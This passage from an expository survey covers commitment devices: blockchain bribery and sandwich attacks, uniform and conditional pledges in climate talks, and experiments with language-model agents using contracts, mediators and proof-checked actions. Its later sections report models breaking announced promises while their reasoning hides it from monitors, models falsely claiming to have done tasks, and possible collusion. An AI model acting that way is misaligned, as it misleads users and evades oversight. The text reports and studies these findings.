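Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, object that voters in this attack would still have to trust the attacker. They wrote working contracts that automatically pay validators who prove they have broken the rules. They calculated that bribes of less than 0.09 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $334, could be enough to replace a block if enough validators cared only about money. Another of their contracts pays validators to leave the network, but a validator could take the money and return under a new address.

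Commitments of this kind might also restrain people who set fees. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) considers an automated exchange where the people who supply the currency for trading could commit to moving their money to a fee-free copy of the exchange if its governors raised the fee above a certain level. This is also only a model, and it assumes that the suppliers can act together.

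### Profiting from commitments that others can see

On real blockchains, people already profit on a large scale by seeing others' commitments and deciding the order in which they take effect. This profit is called maximal extractable value.

The most notorious method is the sandwich attack. A trader exchanging one currency for another submits a public order that includes the worst price they will accept. An attacker buys the currency the trader wants just before the order goes through, which raises the price, and sells it just afterwards. Committing first and in public is an advantage in a Stackelberg market, but here it lets the attacker work out how much they can take from the trader.

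*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on 10 May 2025. A trader spent 0.83 ether on the currency RATO and received about 157 million units, but would have received 167 million without the attack. The attacker made about $128. A sample from October 2022 to September 2024 contained more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day. *SoK* (2026) cites an estimate by Chi and colleagues that extractable value on Ethereum came to about $675 million before a 2022 change in how the network chooses who adds blocks.

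Sandwich attacks can still hit users who try to protect themselves by hiding their orders until they have gone through. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 such attacks on privately submitted orders in November and December 2024. Users lost about $409,000 and attackers gained about $294,000, so about $115,000 of the losses did not go to the attackers. One operator made about 65% of the purchases that opened these attacks.

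*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwich attacks on the major rollups it studied. Rollups are networks that process transactions separately before recording them on Ethereum. In the rollups studied, a central operator keeps pending orders private, but users still have to trust the operator, who can see every order.

*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists other approaches, including auctioning the right to order transactions and sharing out the profits. Similarly, if the seller in the auction with three buyers also controlled the order of the contracts, it might recover part of its loss by selling the first place. Leading rather than following is worth 3 to buyer 1, 4 to buyer 2 and 5 to buyer 3.

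### Mediators with interests of their own

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) presents maximal extractable value as a warning for researchers who want AI systems to cooperate by making commitments. Many proposals rely on a trusted mediator, like the one in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work. Those who order transactions on a blockchain are also mediators, and they use what they see for their own benefit. Similarly, in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees bids of 10 and 6 could add a fake bid of 9.99 to raise the price.

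A mediator might also take bribes. In one of the paper's examples, two drivers meet at a junction, and a random signal tells each whether to go fast, take care or stop. If both obey, each gets about 4.3 on average. A driver who paid for a favourable signal would get 7, and so could offer the mediator more than 2 each time. The other driver couldn't prove the signal was rigged, because a fair one would sometimes give the same result.

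Sun and colleagues also expect AI agents to compete to become the Stackelberg leader. For example, an agent might disrupt a network so that the mediator doesn't receive other agents' commitments. Cryptography could reduce the need to trust a mediator, but it can't ensure that agents report their information truthfully. Sun and colleagues argue from examples and don't test any AI agents. They recommend testing them on blockchains, where real money gives people a reason to look for weaknesses.

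## Individual pledges and common pledges in public-goods negotiations

Governments have tried more than one commitment space in climate negotiations. In the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries tried to negotiate a separate emission limit for each of them. They couldn't agree on how to share out the cuts, so each chose its own limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country announces its own target and faces no penalty for setting a low one or missing it. Several economists have proposed negotiating a single number that applies to every country instead.

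A stable climate is a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. In the earlier cases, customers and sellers often lost when others made commitments. Here, countries outside a commitment gain from it, so each country has a reason to stay out.

### Why separate pledges stay low

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compares different kinds of pledge in a four-player game. Each unit a player invests in a shared project costs the investor 1 and pays something to all four players.

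| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | 200 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Return from each unit anyone invests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Most the player can invest | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total investment above which returns stop | 340 | 340 | 300 | 300 |

Each unit invested returns 2.2 to the group, but A gets back only 0.4 for each unit it invests. Even C, which benefits most, loses 0.2 on each unit it invests. Selfish players who pledge separately therefore pledge nothing, and total welfare is 500. If each invested 75, they would end up with 245, 165, 265 and 185, for a total of 860, the highest possible.

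In some public-goods games, players would contribute something even without an agreement. Pledging one after another can then lead to a worse outcome. As Gächter and colleagues explain, Hal Varian showed in 1994 that the first player may contribute nothing and rely on the others to provide the good.

*On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2017) compares the Paris approach to a government that lets power stations negotiate their own pollution limits and doesn't punish them for setting weak limits or exceeding them. Few people would expect such a policy to reduce pollution much.

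### One number that binds everyone

Suppose instead that each of the four players proposes a minimum investment, and the lowest proposal binds them all. If A's proposal isn't the lowest, raising it changes nothing. If it is the lowest, raising it by 1 makes all four players invest 1 more, so A gets back 1.6 for the extra 1 it invests.

Nobody has to invest more than the lowest proposal, so a player takes no risk by proposing a high number. Each player therefore does best to propose the level it would like everyone to invest. C and D propose 75, because they gain nothing once the total passes 300. A and B would like to go higher, so 75 is the lowest proposal and total welfare reaches 860.

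A bad equilibrium remains in which two players propose zero, because neither can raise the minimum alone. But proposing zero is never better for a player than proposing its preferred level, and sometimes worse, so there is little reason to expect it. The rule also works only with enough participants. If only A and C negotiate, each unit that A adds to the minimum returns only 0.8 to A, so A proposes zero.

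### The argument for a common carbon price

For climate change, the single number could be a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions. Each country could charge it through a tax or by selling permits, and would keep the revenue. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, Weitzman (2014) argued that negotiating such a price gives each country a self-interested reason not to free-ride.

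In one example, three blocs of countries have equal populations and would cut their emissions by equal amounts in response to a price.

| | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the bloc from each tonne emitted anywhere | $12 | $18 | $30 |
| Price the bloc would set for itself alone | $12 | $18 | $30 |
| Price the bloc would want everyone to charge | $36 | $54 | $90 |

Under a common price, every tonne a bloc cuts comes with two more tonnes cut elsewhere, so each tonne it cuts brings it three times the benefit of cutting alone. Even bloc 1, which suffers least from emissions, wants a common price higher than any bloc would set for itself.

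The efficient price is $60, the total harm that a tonne does to all three countries. A majority vote would set the price at $54. Weitzman showed that, when countries respond to prices in the same way, the ratio of the majority-vote price to the efficient price equals the ratio of the median harm to the average harm, which here is $18 to $20. If the lowest proposal applied, the price would be $36.

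The argument is weaker when countries differ more. Weitzman found that a country wants a lower common price if climate change harms it less, or if the price would make it cut its emissions more than others do. If bloc 1 had many coal plants and would make half the world's cuts, it would want a price of only $24. A country that expected no harm would want no price.

Under the lowest-proposal rule, one such country could hold everyone to zero. The UN's climate talks have a similar problem because they require near-unanimity. A majority vote would avoid this, but the outvoted countries would have to accept a price they opposed. Weitzman supposed that enough countries would agree to be bound by the vote, an assumption he called heroic.

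Weitzman was more confident that the vote would choose a sensible price. He cited a rough calculation by Matthew Kotchen in which a majority of the world's population would favour $51 a tonne when the efficient price was $40. Weitzman considered the difference too small to matter, since other estimates of the efficient price ranged from under $10 to over $100.

### Three kinds of pledge in the laboratory

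Schmidt and Ockenfels ran their experiment in Munich in 2018, with 500 participants and no mention of climate change. People played in groups of four that changed after each of five rounds. They first decided whether to take part in the negotiation. Those who did exchanged proposals for three minutes and then made their commitments, while the others remained free to invest whatever they liked. Each person played under one of three rules:

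- Individual pledges: each participant committed only itself.
- Tailored pledges: participants proposed a list with an amount for each of them, which became binding only if they all chose the same list.
- Uniform pledges: the lowest proposed minimum bound every participant.

The table gives investment as a percentage of the efficient level.

| | Individual | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
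| Unequal players, binding pledges | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Unequal players, non-binding pledges | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Equal players, binding pledges | 41% | 58% | 57% |

Individual pledges did better than the theory predicts, since many people will contribute something even when it costs them money. But with unequal players and binding pledges, the uniform rule produced nearly twice as much investment as either individual or tailored pledges. Players earned about 33 more on average under the uniform rule than with individual pledges, whereas tailored pledges made no clear difference to earnings.

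Tailored pledges failed mainly because only 43% of negotiations over them ended in agreement. The groups that did agree committed to 87% of the efficient level, compared with 96% for groups in which all four players took part under the uniform rule.

When participants disagreed under the uniform rule, the lowest number still applied, but when they disagreed about a tailored list, nobody was bound. Some of the uniform rule's advantage may therefore come from how it settles disagreements rather than from having one number for everyone.

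Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute most of the advantage of uniform pledges to inequality, because unequal players have no obvious list of tailored pledges to agree on. They note that the two rules did equally well when players had identical money and returns. But tailored negotiations between equal players still failed about half the time. The gap closed mostly because uniform pledges did worse, with participation falling from 82% to 63%.

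Upadhyay (2025) reported an experiment with people who differed in how much they cared about the worst-off player. Participants contributed more when they could form coalitions first, because people with similar preferences could group together.

### Conditional contributions

A uniform pledge makes everyone accept the same condition, while a conditional contribution mechanism lets each player choose its own. *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a simple version in which players offer to contribute if at least a certain number of people do so.

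In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let players vary the amount too. Each round, a player makes two offers of the form "I will contribute this much if the total is at least that much."

With two offers, a player can propose a better agreement without withdrawing the existing one, as a player with only one offer would have to. Suppose four equal players each get 0.55 from every unit contributed, and all contribute 20, so each gains 24. One player would like everyone to contribute 40. That player can repeat the existing offer to contribute 20 if the total is at least 80, and add an offer to contribute 40 if the total is at least 160. If the others make the same offers, each can gain 48. If they don't, the old agreement still stands.

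The condition has to be strict enough to protect the player making the offer. If the player offered to contribute 40 on condition that the total reached only 100, the others could go on contributing 20 each, and its gain would fall from 24 to 15. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos call an offer unexploitable if it avoids this kind of risk. They proved that players who keep choosing unexploitable offers that are at least as good for them as the last outcome eventually reach Pareto-efficient outcomes. In their laboratory experiment, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when players knew each other's payoffs.

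*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the theory to players who can contribute in several ways. A country might offer to cut emissions, pay into a fund and ban deforestation, all on condition that others do enough. The mechanism picks a combination that fits everyone's offers, or a default if there is none. It then resets each player's offers to match the outcome before the next round.

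Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari and colleagues in which conditional contributions worked in groups of up to 15. He also helped set up a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each person chose a number x and promised to give x euros if at least x people promised x euros or more. It raised more than €60,000.

The theory relies on repeated play. If the players use the mechanism only once, there are many equilibria, including one where they stay at the default. The mechanism can also harm outsiders. Oechssler's theory applies to firms competing on quantity "if we ignore consumers' welfare", so such firms could use conditional offers to restrict their output.

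### Conditional laws

Countries could make conditional offers without signing a treaty. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, suggest that each parliament pass its own law stating what the country will do if others do enough. They compare this to an agreement among US states that takes effect only once enough states have joined, and that commits them to support the winner of the national popular vote for president.

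In one example, country A passes a law to cut 1 unit for every 2 units cut worldwide, up to a maximum of 10. Countries B, C and D each pass a law to cut 8 if the worldwide total is at least 30. Until D acts, the other three can't reach 30, so none of them has to cut anything. Once D passes its law, A must cut 10 and the others 8 each, for a total of 34.

All four countries would also keep their promises if none of them cut anything. The promises alone therefore don't determine the outcome, just as when two players each promise to copy the other. Heitzig and colleagues solve this by binding the countries to the largest cuts that fit all the laws.

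In theory, countries that can talk beforehand should reach an efficient result straight away. In computer simulations of a simple game, learning programs did significantly better with negotiation than without it, but didn't reach the equilibria the theory predicts. Results in a more detailed model of the climate and the economy were mixed. Heitzig and colleagues note that a country already making large cuts unconditionally has less left to offer, so conditional bargaining may reward countries that have held back.

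### Matching what others give

Another approach is to promise a contribution in proportion to someone else's. Suppose two countries each get 0.6 from every unit of emissions cut by either country, and a unit costs 1 to cut. Neither will cut on its own. But if the second promises to match the first's cuts one for one, the first gets 1.2 for each unit it pays for, so it will cut.

The second country can promise less, because any rate above two thirds makes cutting worthwhile for the first. At a rate of 0.7, the first gains 0.02 for each unit it cuts and the second gains 0.32. As with side payments, if only one player can make promises, that player may get the other to cooperate and still keep most of the benefit.

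Players may do better if both can promise to match each other's contributions. In *Understanding Collective Action*, Guttman (1978) found that matching leads identical, fully informed players to a Pareto-efficient result. Varian showed that two players reach an efficient outcome if each first sets a rate at which it will subsidise the other's contributions.

In *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (2020), Molina, Akçay and colleagues proved that matching can also help two unequal countries. The countries first choose their matching rates and then the cuts they will make unconditionally. In equilibrium, both emit less and are better off than without an agreement, and no small change in emissions could benefit both. An earlier paper had claimed similar results for any number of countries, but Molina and colleagues found errors in its proof, so the case of three or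 more countries remains open.

Guttman (1986), in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, tested the idea of matching in the laboratory. The results supported it over the standard theory, in which each player takes the others' contributions as given. Players tended to give more when others did.

A country that promises to match others' cuts without limit doesn't know how much it will have to cut until they act. Country A in the example of conditional laws avoids this by capping its cuts at 10. Under the uniform rule, a player's own proposal serves as the cap.

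### Staying out and breaking promises

Countries may have an incentive to stay out of even a good agreement. In the unequal game, if A stays out while the other three negotiate, each of the three does best to propose a minimum of 80, the highest the experiment allowed. A can then invest nothing and end up with 296, compared with 245 if it joins. Each of the other players also gains by being the only one to stay out, so full participation isn't an equilibrium for selfish players.

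In the experiment, 82% of the unequal players took part anyway. This is encouraging, but most were students playing for about €20 on average, and a government might calculate more carefully. With almost 200 countries, each could also assume that its absence would make little difference.

Some economists would start with a smaller group of countries. William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. He calculated that with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 5% tariff would lead most emitters to join. Countries outside the club would have no say in the price but would have to pay the tariff.

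An early agreement among a few countries may weaken others' efforts. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (2017) found that side deals before the main talks didn't necessarily promote cooperation. When high emitters offered larger cuts, low emitters tended to offer less.

Unequal interests can also prevent any agreement. *Navigating the plastic crisis* (2026) describes failed international talks on plastics, in which oil producers and developing countries prioritised revenue and growth, while industrialised countries wanted strict environmental standards.

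Countries that join may break their promises. Kyoto's limits were legally binding, but nobody could enforce them, and Canada, Japan and Russia later refused to take on further commitments. Heitzig and colleagues hope that citizens could go to court to make governments obey their own conditional laws. That would depend on the courts, and on parliaments not repealing those laws.

When Schmidt and Ockenfels made pledges non-binding, people under the individual-pledge rule promised 65% of the efficient level but invested only 34%. Those under the uniform rule promised 78% and invested 52%. Enforcement raises investment most when people have already promised a lot. It added 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, but only 11 to 14 under the others.

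### What a single number leaves out

A uniform rule can't adjust for different circumstances, but how much this matters depends on what the rule makes uniform. If every country had to cut emissions by the same percentage, some would make very expensive cuts while others left cheaper ones unmade. With a common price on emissions, each country makes whatever cuts cost less than the price, so the world gets its total reduction as cheaply as possible. This issue didn't arise in the experiment, because a unit of investment cost every player the same.

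The greater difficulty is dividing the gains. When all four players invest 75, A and B gain 45 each, D gains 105 and C gains 165. A tailored list could require smaller investments from A and B, if the players could agree on one. In the experiment, no type of player lost on average, but Schmidt and Ockenfels' estimates imply that their gains differed widely. Averaged over the three rules, C ended a round with about 87 more than it started with, D with 67 more, B with 35 and A with 18.

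Side payments could compensate the countries that gain least, but negotiators would have to agree on a separate payment for each one. Weitzman thought this would still be easier than dividing up tradable emission permits. At $40 a tonne, a year's permits for the whole world would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Equal permits per person would force countries like the US and Japan to buy huge numbers from abroad, while equal percentage cuts would seem unjust to China and India. With a common price, each country keeps its own revenue, so countries have less to fight over.

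Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that for some purposes countries could agree on a uniform proportion instead of a uniform amount. Each country might pay the same percentage of its national income into a climate fund, or pay in proportion to its past emissions. Negotiators would still have to settle only one number for the payments, but they would also have to decide who receives the money.

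## Language-model agents given mediators and contracts

People and companies increasingly use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as agents that buy, book and negotiate for them. A language model can follow written rules for almost any game, so researchers can give the same players several commitment devices and compare the results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with mediators and contracts. For comparison, it tested mechanisms without commitments, in which players meet repeatedly or see each other's records.

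### Six models in four dilemmas

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs.
- In a public-goods game, three players each keep one unit or contribute it, and each unit contributed pays 0.5 to all three.
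- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other.
- In a trust game, both players get 10 if the first invests and the second shares the returns. If the second keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If the first doesn't invest and the second wouldn't have shared, both get 4.

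In each game, selfish reasoning leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, each player gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, until both name $2.

For mediation and contracts, each model wrote and proposed its own mediator or contract, then could vote for any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The players then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or, in the contract case, whether to accept the winning contract, which set payments based on their actions.

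*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives an example of such a contract for the prisoner's dilemma, in which anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. A player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It gets 2 rather than 1.5 if the other cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects. The two payments cancel out if both defect.

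Tewolde and colleagues proved that all the main mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, then with a mediator or a contract the players can get the payoffs from those actions in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds if they meet repeatedly, or can see detailed records of each other's past, as long as play is likely enough to continue. In each case, if anyone departs from the plan, everyone returns to the original equilibrium.

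But there is still a bad equilibrium in which everyone always defects and rejects every contract, since nobody gains by changing alone. So we can't tell from the theorem whether real agents will cooperate, or which mechanism will work best.

### How much each mechanism helped

Scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs are 1 and 2, so a payoff of 1.7 scores 0.7. The table shows scores averaged over all four games.

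| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Contracts brought the models four fifths of the way from universal defection to full cooperation.

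Records of past play helped much less. The fuller records also showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, which in theory lets players tell justified punishment from selfishness, but the models did slightly worse with this extra information. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

Contracts did better than mediators mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator, even when delegating was clearly best for them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". With a contract in force, the remaining choice was simpler.

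One good proposal could win the vote, so the models didn't need to write good terms every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, compared with 94% in the public-goods game. The trust game was harder, and most models wrote such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. Contracts also didn't help GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in the stag hunt, although every other mechanism solved the game for them.

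The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly about their own payoffs. This suggests that they cooperated because the mechanism made it worthwhile, as the theory assumes, rather than out of goodwill.

Some evidence comes from larger groups. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 language-model agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. The guarantee worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In separate public-goods experiments, reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that could punish free-riders.

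### Who gained from the contracts

The average score for contracts hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Score with contracts, all models equally common | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
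| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Full cooperation gives the highest total payoff in all four games, and contracts only move payoffs between players. A model can therefore average more than 1 only if others average less. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract might make both players cooperate but require one to pay the other 0.3, so they would score 0.7 and 1.3. A player who defects against a cooperator and pays nothing scores 2, while the cooperator scores −1.

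Tewolde and colleagues say Claude scored low because it was sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected. Its results also varied a lot from game to game, so the average of 0.56 is imprecise.

They then calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most, starting from equal shares and continuing for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, switching made outcomes worse because cooperative models lost out to defectors. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, it brought the average score to almost 1. Under contracts, Claude did better as the occasional defectors became rarer, while the score of Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.14 to 1.00 because few players were left to exploit.

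This is encouraging for contracts because it suggests that competition between models could strengthen cooperation. But the calculation changes only how common each model is, and doesn't account for the possibility that developers will train new models to exploit the mechanism. The six models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The scores include only the players' payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude at others' expense.

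### Agents that learn to make contracts

Before language models could negotiate in words, researchers studied agents that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments for particular actions, and any other agent can veto it. They proved that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff.

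The proposer wants to maximise the total because it can keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row could propose the fine of 1.5 for defecting and also charge Column 1 for signing. Both would then cooperate, leaving Row with 3 and Column with 1. Column would also get 1 by refusing, so it has no reason to object. Row does better than it could with the one-sided promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model, where players can offer payments but not demand them.

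The result requires agents to accept contracts that benefit them. If each expected another to veto, all of them might veto, and none could change the outcome by accepting alone. The result also requires a single proposer. If several agents can make proposals at different times, one may use an early contract to strengthen its position for a later one, which can reduce total welfare. A designer could make the division fairer by capping the payments, but this might also reduce total welfare.

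Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract lets the others pay the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slow cars loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to hold back.

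Ordinary learning methods found good contracts in simple games but often failed in the river game with more agents. Agents that haven't yet learned how to act under a contract can't judge its value, so they may settle on a bad one. The researchers first trained the agents under random contracts, then let them learn which to propose and accept. In the complex games, this nearly always did at least as well as training a single controller to maximise everyone's total payoff. But the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

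Zhu and colleagues had agents commit to actions rather than payments. Each agent proposes an action for itself, and all the agents see the combined plan. The plan becomes binding if they all accept it; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. Each agent learns what to propose, when to accept and how to act if there is no deal, taking into account how its proposal affects whether the others accept.

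In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to reject any plan in which they would cooperate while the other player defected. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but the agents didn't settle on it.

Some games require longer commitments. In one of Zhu and colleagues' games, a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No plan for a single round can benefit both, but if they take turns over two rounds, each ends up with 1. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to do this.

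The method also worked in public-goods games with up to ten agents, which accepted more than 99% of the joint plans. But the training in these tests penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than it would be without a deal, which helped the agents find good plans.

When Zhu and colleagues ran Christoffersen and colleagues' method on the prisoner's dilemma, it led to mutual defection, although it had produced full cooperation in the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of hand-designed contracts, so the comparison mainly shows how much the older method depends on a good choice of contract. Payments still have an advantage where one side must lose from the efficient outcome. For example, a car gains nothing by letting the ambulance pass, so under Zhu and colleagues' rule it would reject any plan that made it wait.

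### Contracts in code and contracts in words

Language models can write contracts as well as choose the numbers in them. They can also write whole strategies as code for other agents to read, which makes Tennenholtz's programs more practical. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had them do this in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. An agreement in code may miss something that ordinary language would cover, but ordinary language may be vague.

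*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a board game. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a grid of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

Players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but without a contract they can break these promises. The six models broke 32% of their promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

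With a contract, the players first negotiated which squares each would pay for. In the code version, another model turned their agreement into a short list of squares and payments. Both players had to approve the list, and the game then made the payments automatically. In the natural-language version, the other model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

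On boards where neither player could finish alone, the results were:

| Contract | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Code | 79% |
| Natural language | 46% |

Natural-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four in total, so they usually had to make further deals. They proposed only 1.4 further deals per game with natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 with code. In 94% of the cases where they turned down a deal, they said their contract made it unnecessary, compared with 74% with code. Players with natural-language contracts seem to have relied too much on agreements that didn't cover all the squares they needed. A short list of the covered squares might have made the missing ones easier to notice, so a clear summary in ordinary language might work as well as code.

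On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Code contracts raised the weaker player's points by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player could have gained too. Without a deal, it would finish with 70 points and the weaker player would get nothing. On a suitable board, it could cover one of the weaker player's moves in return for having two of its own covered, and they would finish with 75 and 65. The models tended to agree to cover equal numbers of squares instead.

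Contracts that divided the final points were much less equal than those that divided the cost of moves. On 39% of the boards with a stronger and a weaker player, only one of the two received any points from the other. As with side payments in theory, the form of the contract affected both who gained and how much there was to share.

Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each board once per model and always paired a model with a copy of itself. Their results show that a contract's wording can matter, but the size of the effect might differ for newer models or mixed pairs.

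### Promises with nothing behind them

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied promises that nothing enforces. They told nine models what each player had publicly announced in one of six games, then asked each model for its actual move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Breaking a promise can help the whole group. In one game, everybody loses 5 unless someone volunteers. If all the players have announced that they won't, one who volunteers anyway saves everyone from that loss, itself included. Models broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

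When the models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. A monitor that looked for signs of deliberate deception could therefore miss most of these cases.

However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. The researchers had also told the models to maximise their own payoffs. Game theory predicts that selfish players will ignore such announcements when doing so raises their payoffs, so the result is better evidence that promises need enforcement than that the models are dishonest.

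The rates may also change as players gain experience. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in a repeated public-goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the tenth. They may have become more reliable, or they may only have stopped promising to contribute. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents broke at least 96% of their commitments in every round.

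### Promises an agent cannot carry out

Sometimes an agent has no way to keep its promise. A chatbot asked to remind someone of a bill tomorrow may promise to do so, although it won't run again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 293 requests of this kind. These promises are made to users rather than to other players, but a business partner who relied on one would have the same problem.

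When they had no tools for acting later, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were promises they couldn't keep, and the rest were false claims to have already done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4% of its replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool cut their failure rate to 14.8%. After excluding replies that asked the user for more details, Tang and colleagues found that these models made no matching tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

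They also tried three remedies on the small models. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and can't do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

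Rewriting worked best, but it only removed the empty promise and didn't set the reminder.

The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic checker sometimes counted honest replies as failures. Tang and colleagues calculated that, even allowing for these errors, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time without tools. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies, so its low rate is less certain.

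### Requiring a proof before each action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a way to bind an agent without having to trust it. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easy even though finding one can be hard, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

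In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee.

If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, it can't prove that the booking keeps to the contract, so the booking doesn't go through. The same check stops it from sending the passport elsewhere if a fraudulent email asks it to. Once it proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back. The contract therefore binds both sides, like the enforceable promises that Schelling thought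 a prisoner's dilemma required.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, no agent can break the contract, even a malicious one. But the parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, the program that checks the proofs, and the descriptions of what each tool does. If a payment service charges more than its description allows, the family can exceed its budget even if the proof is correct.

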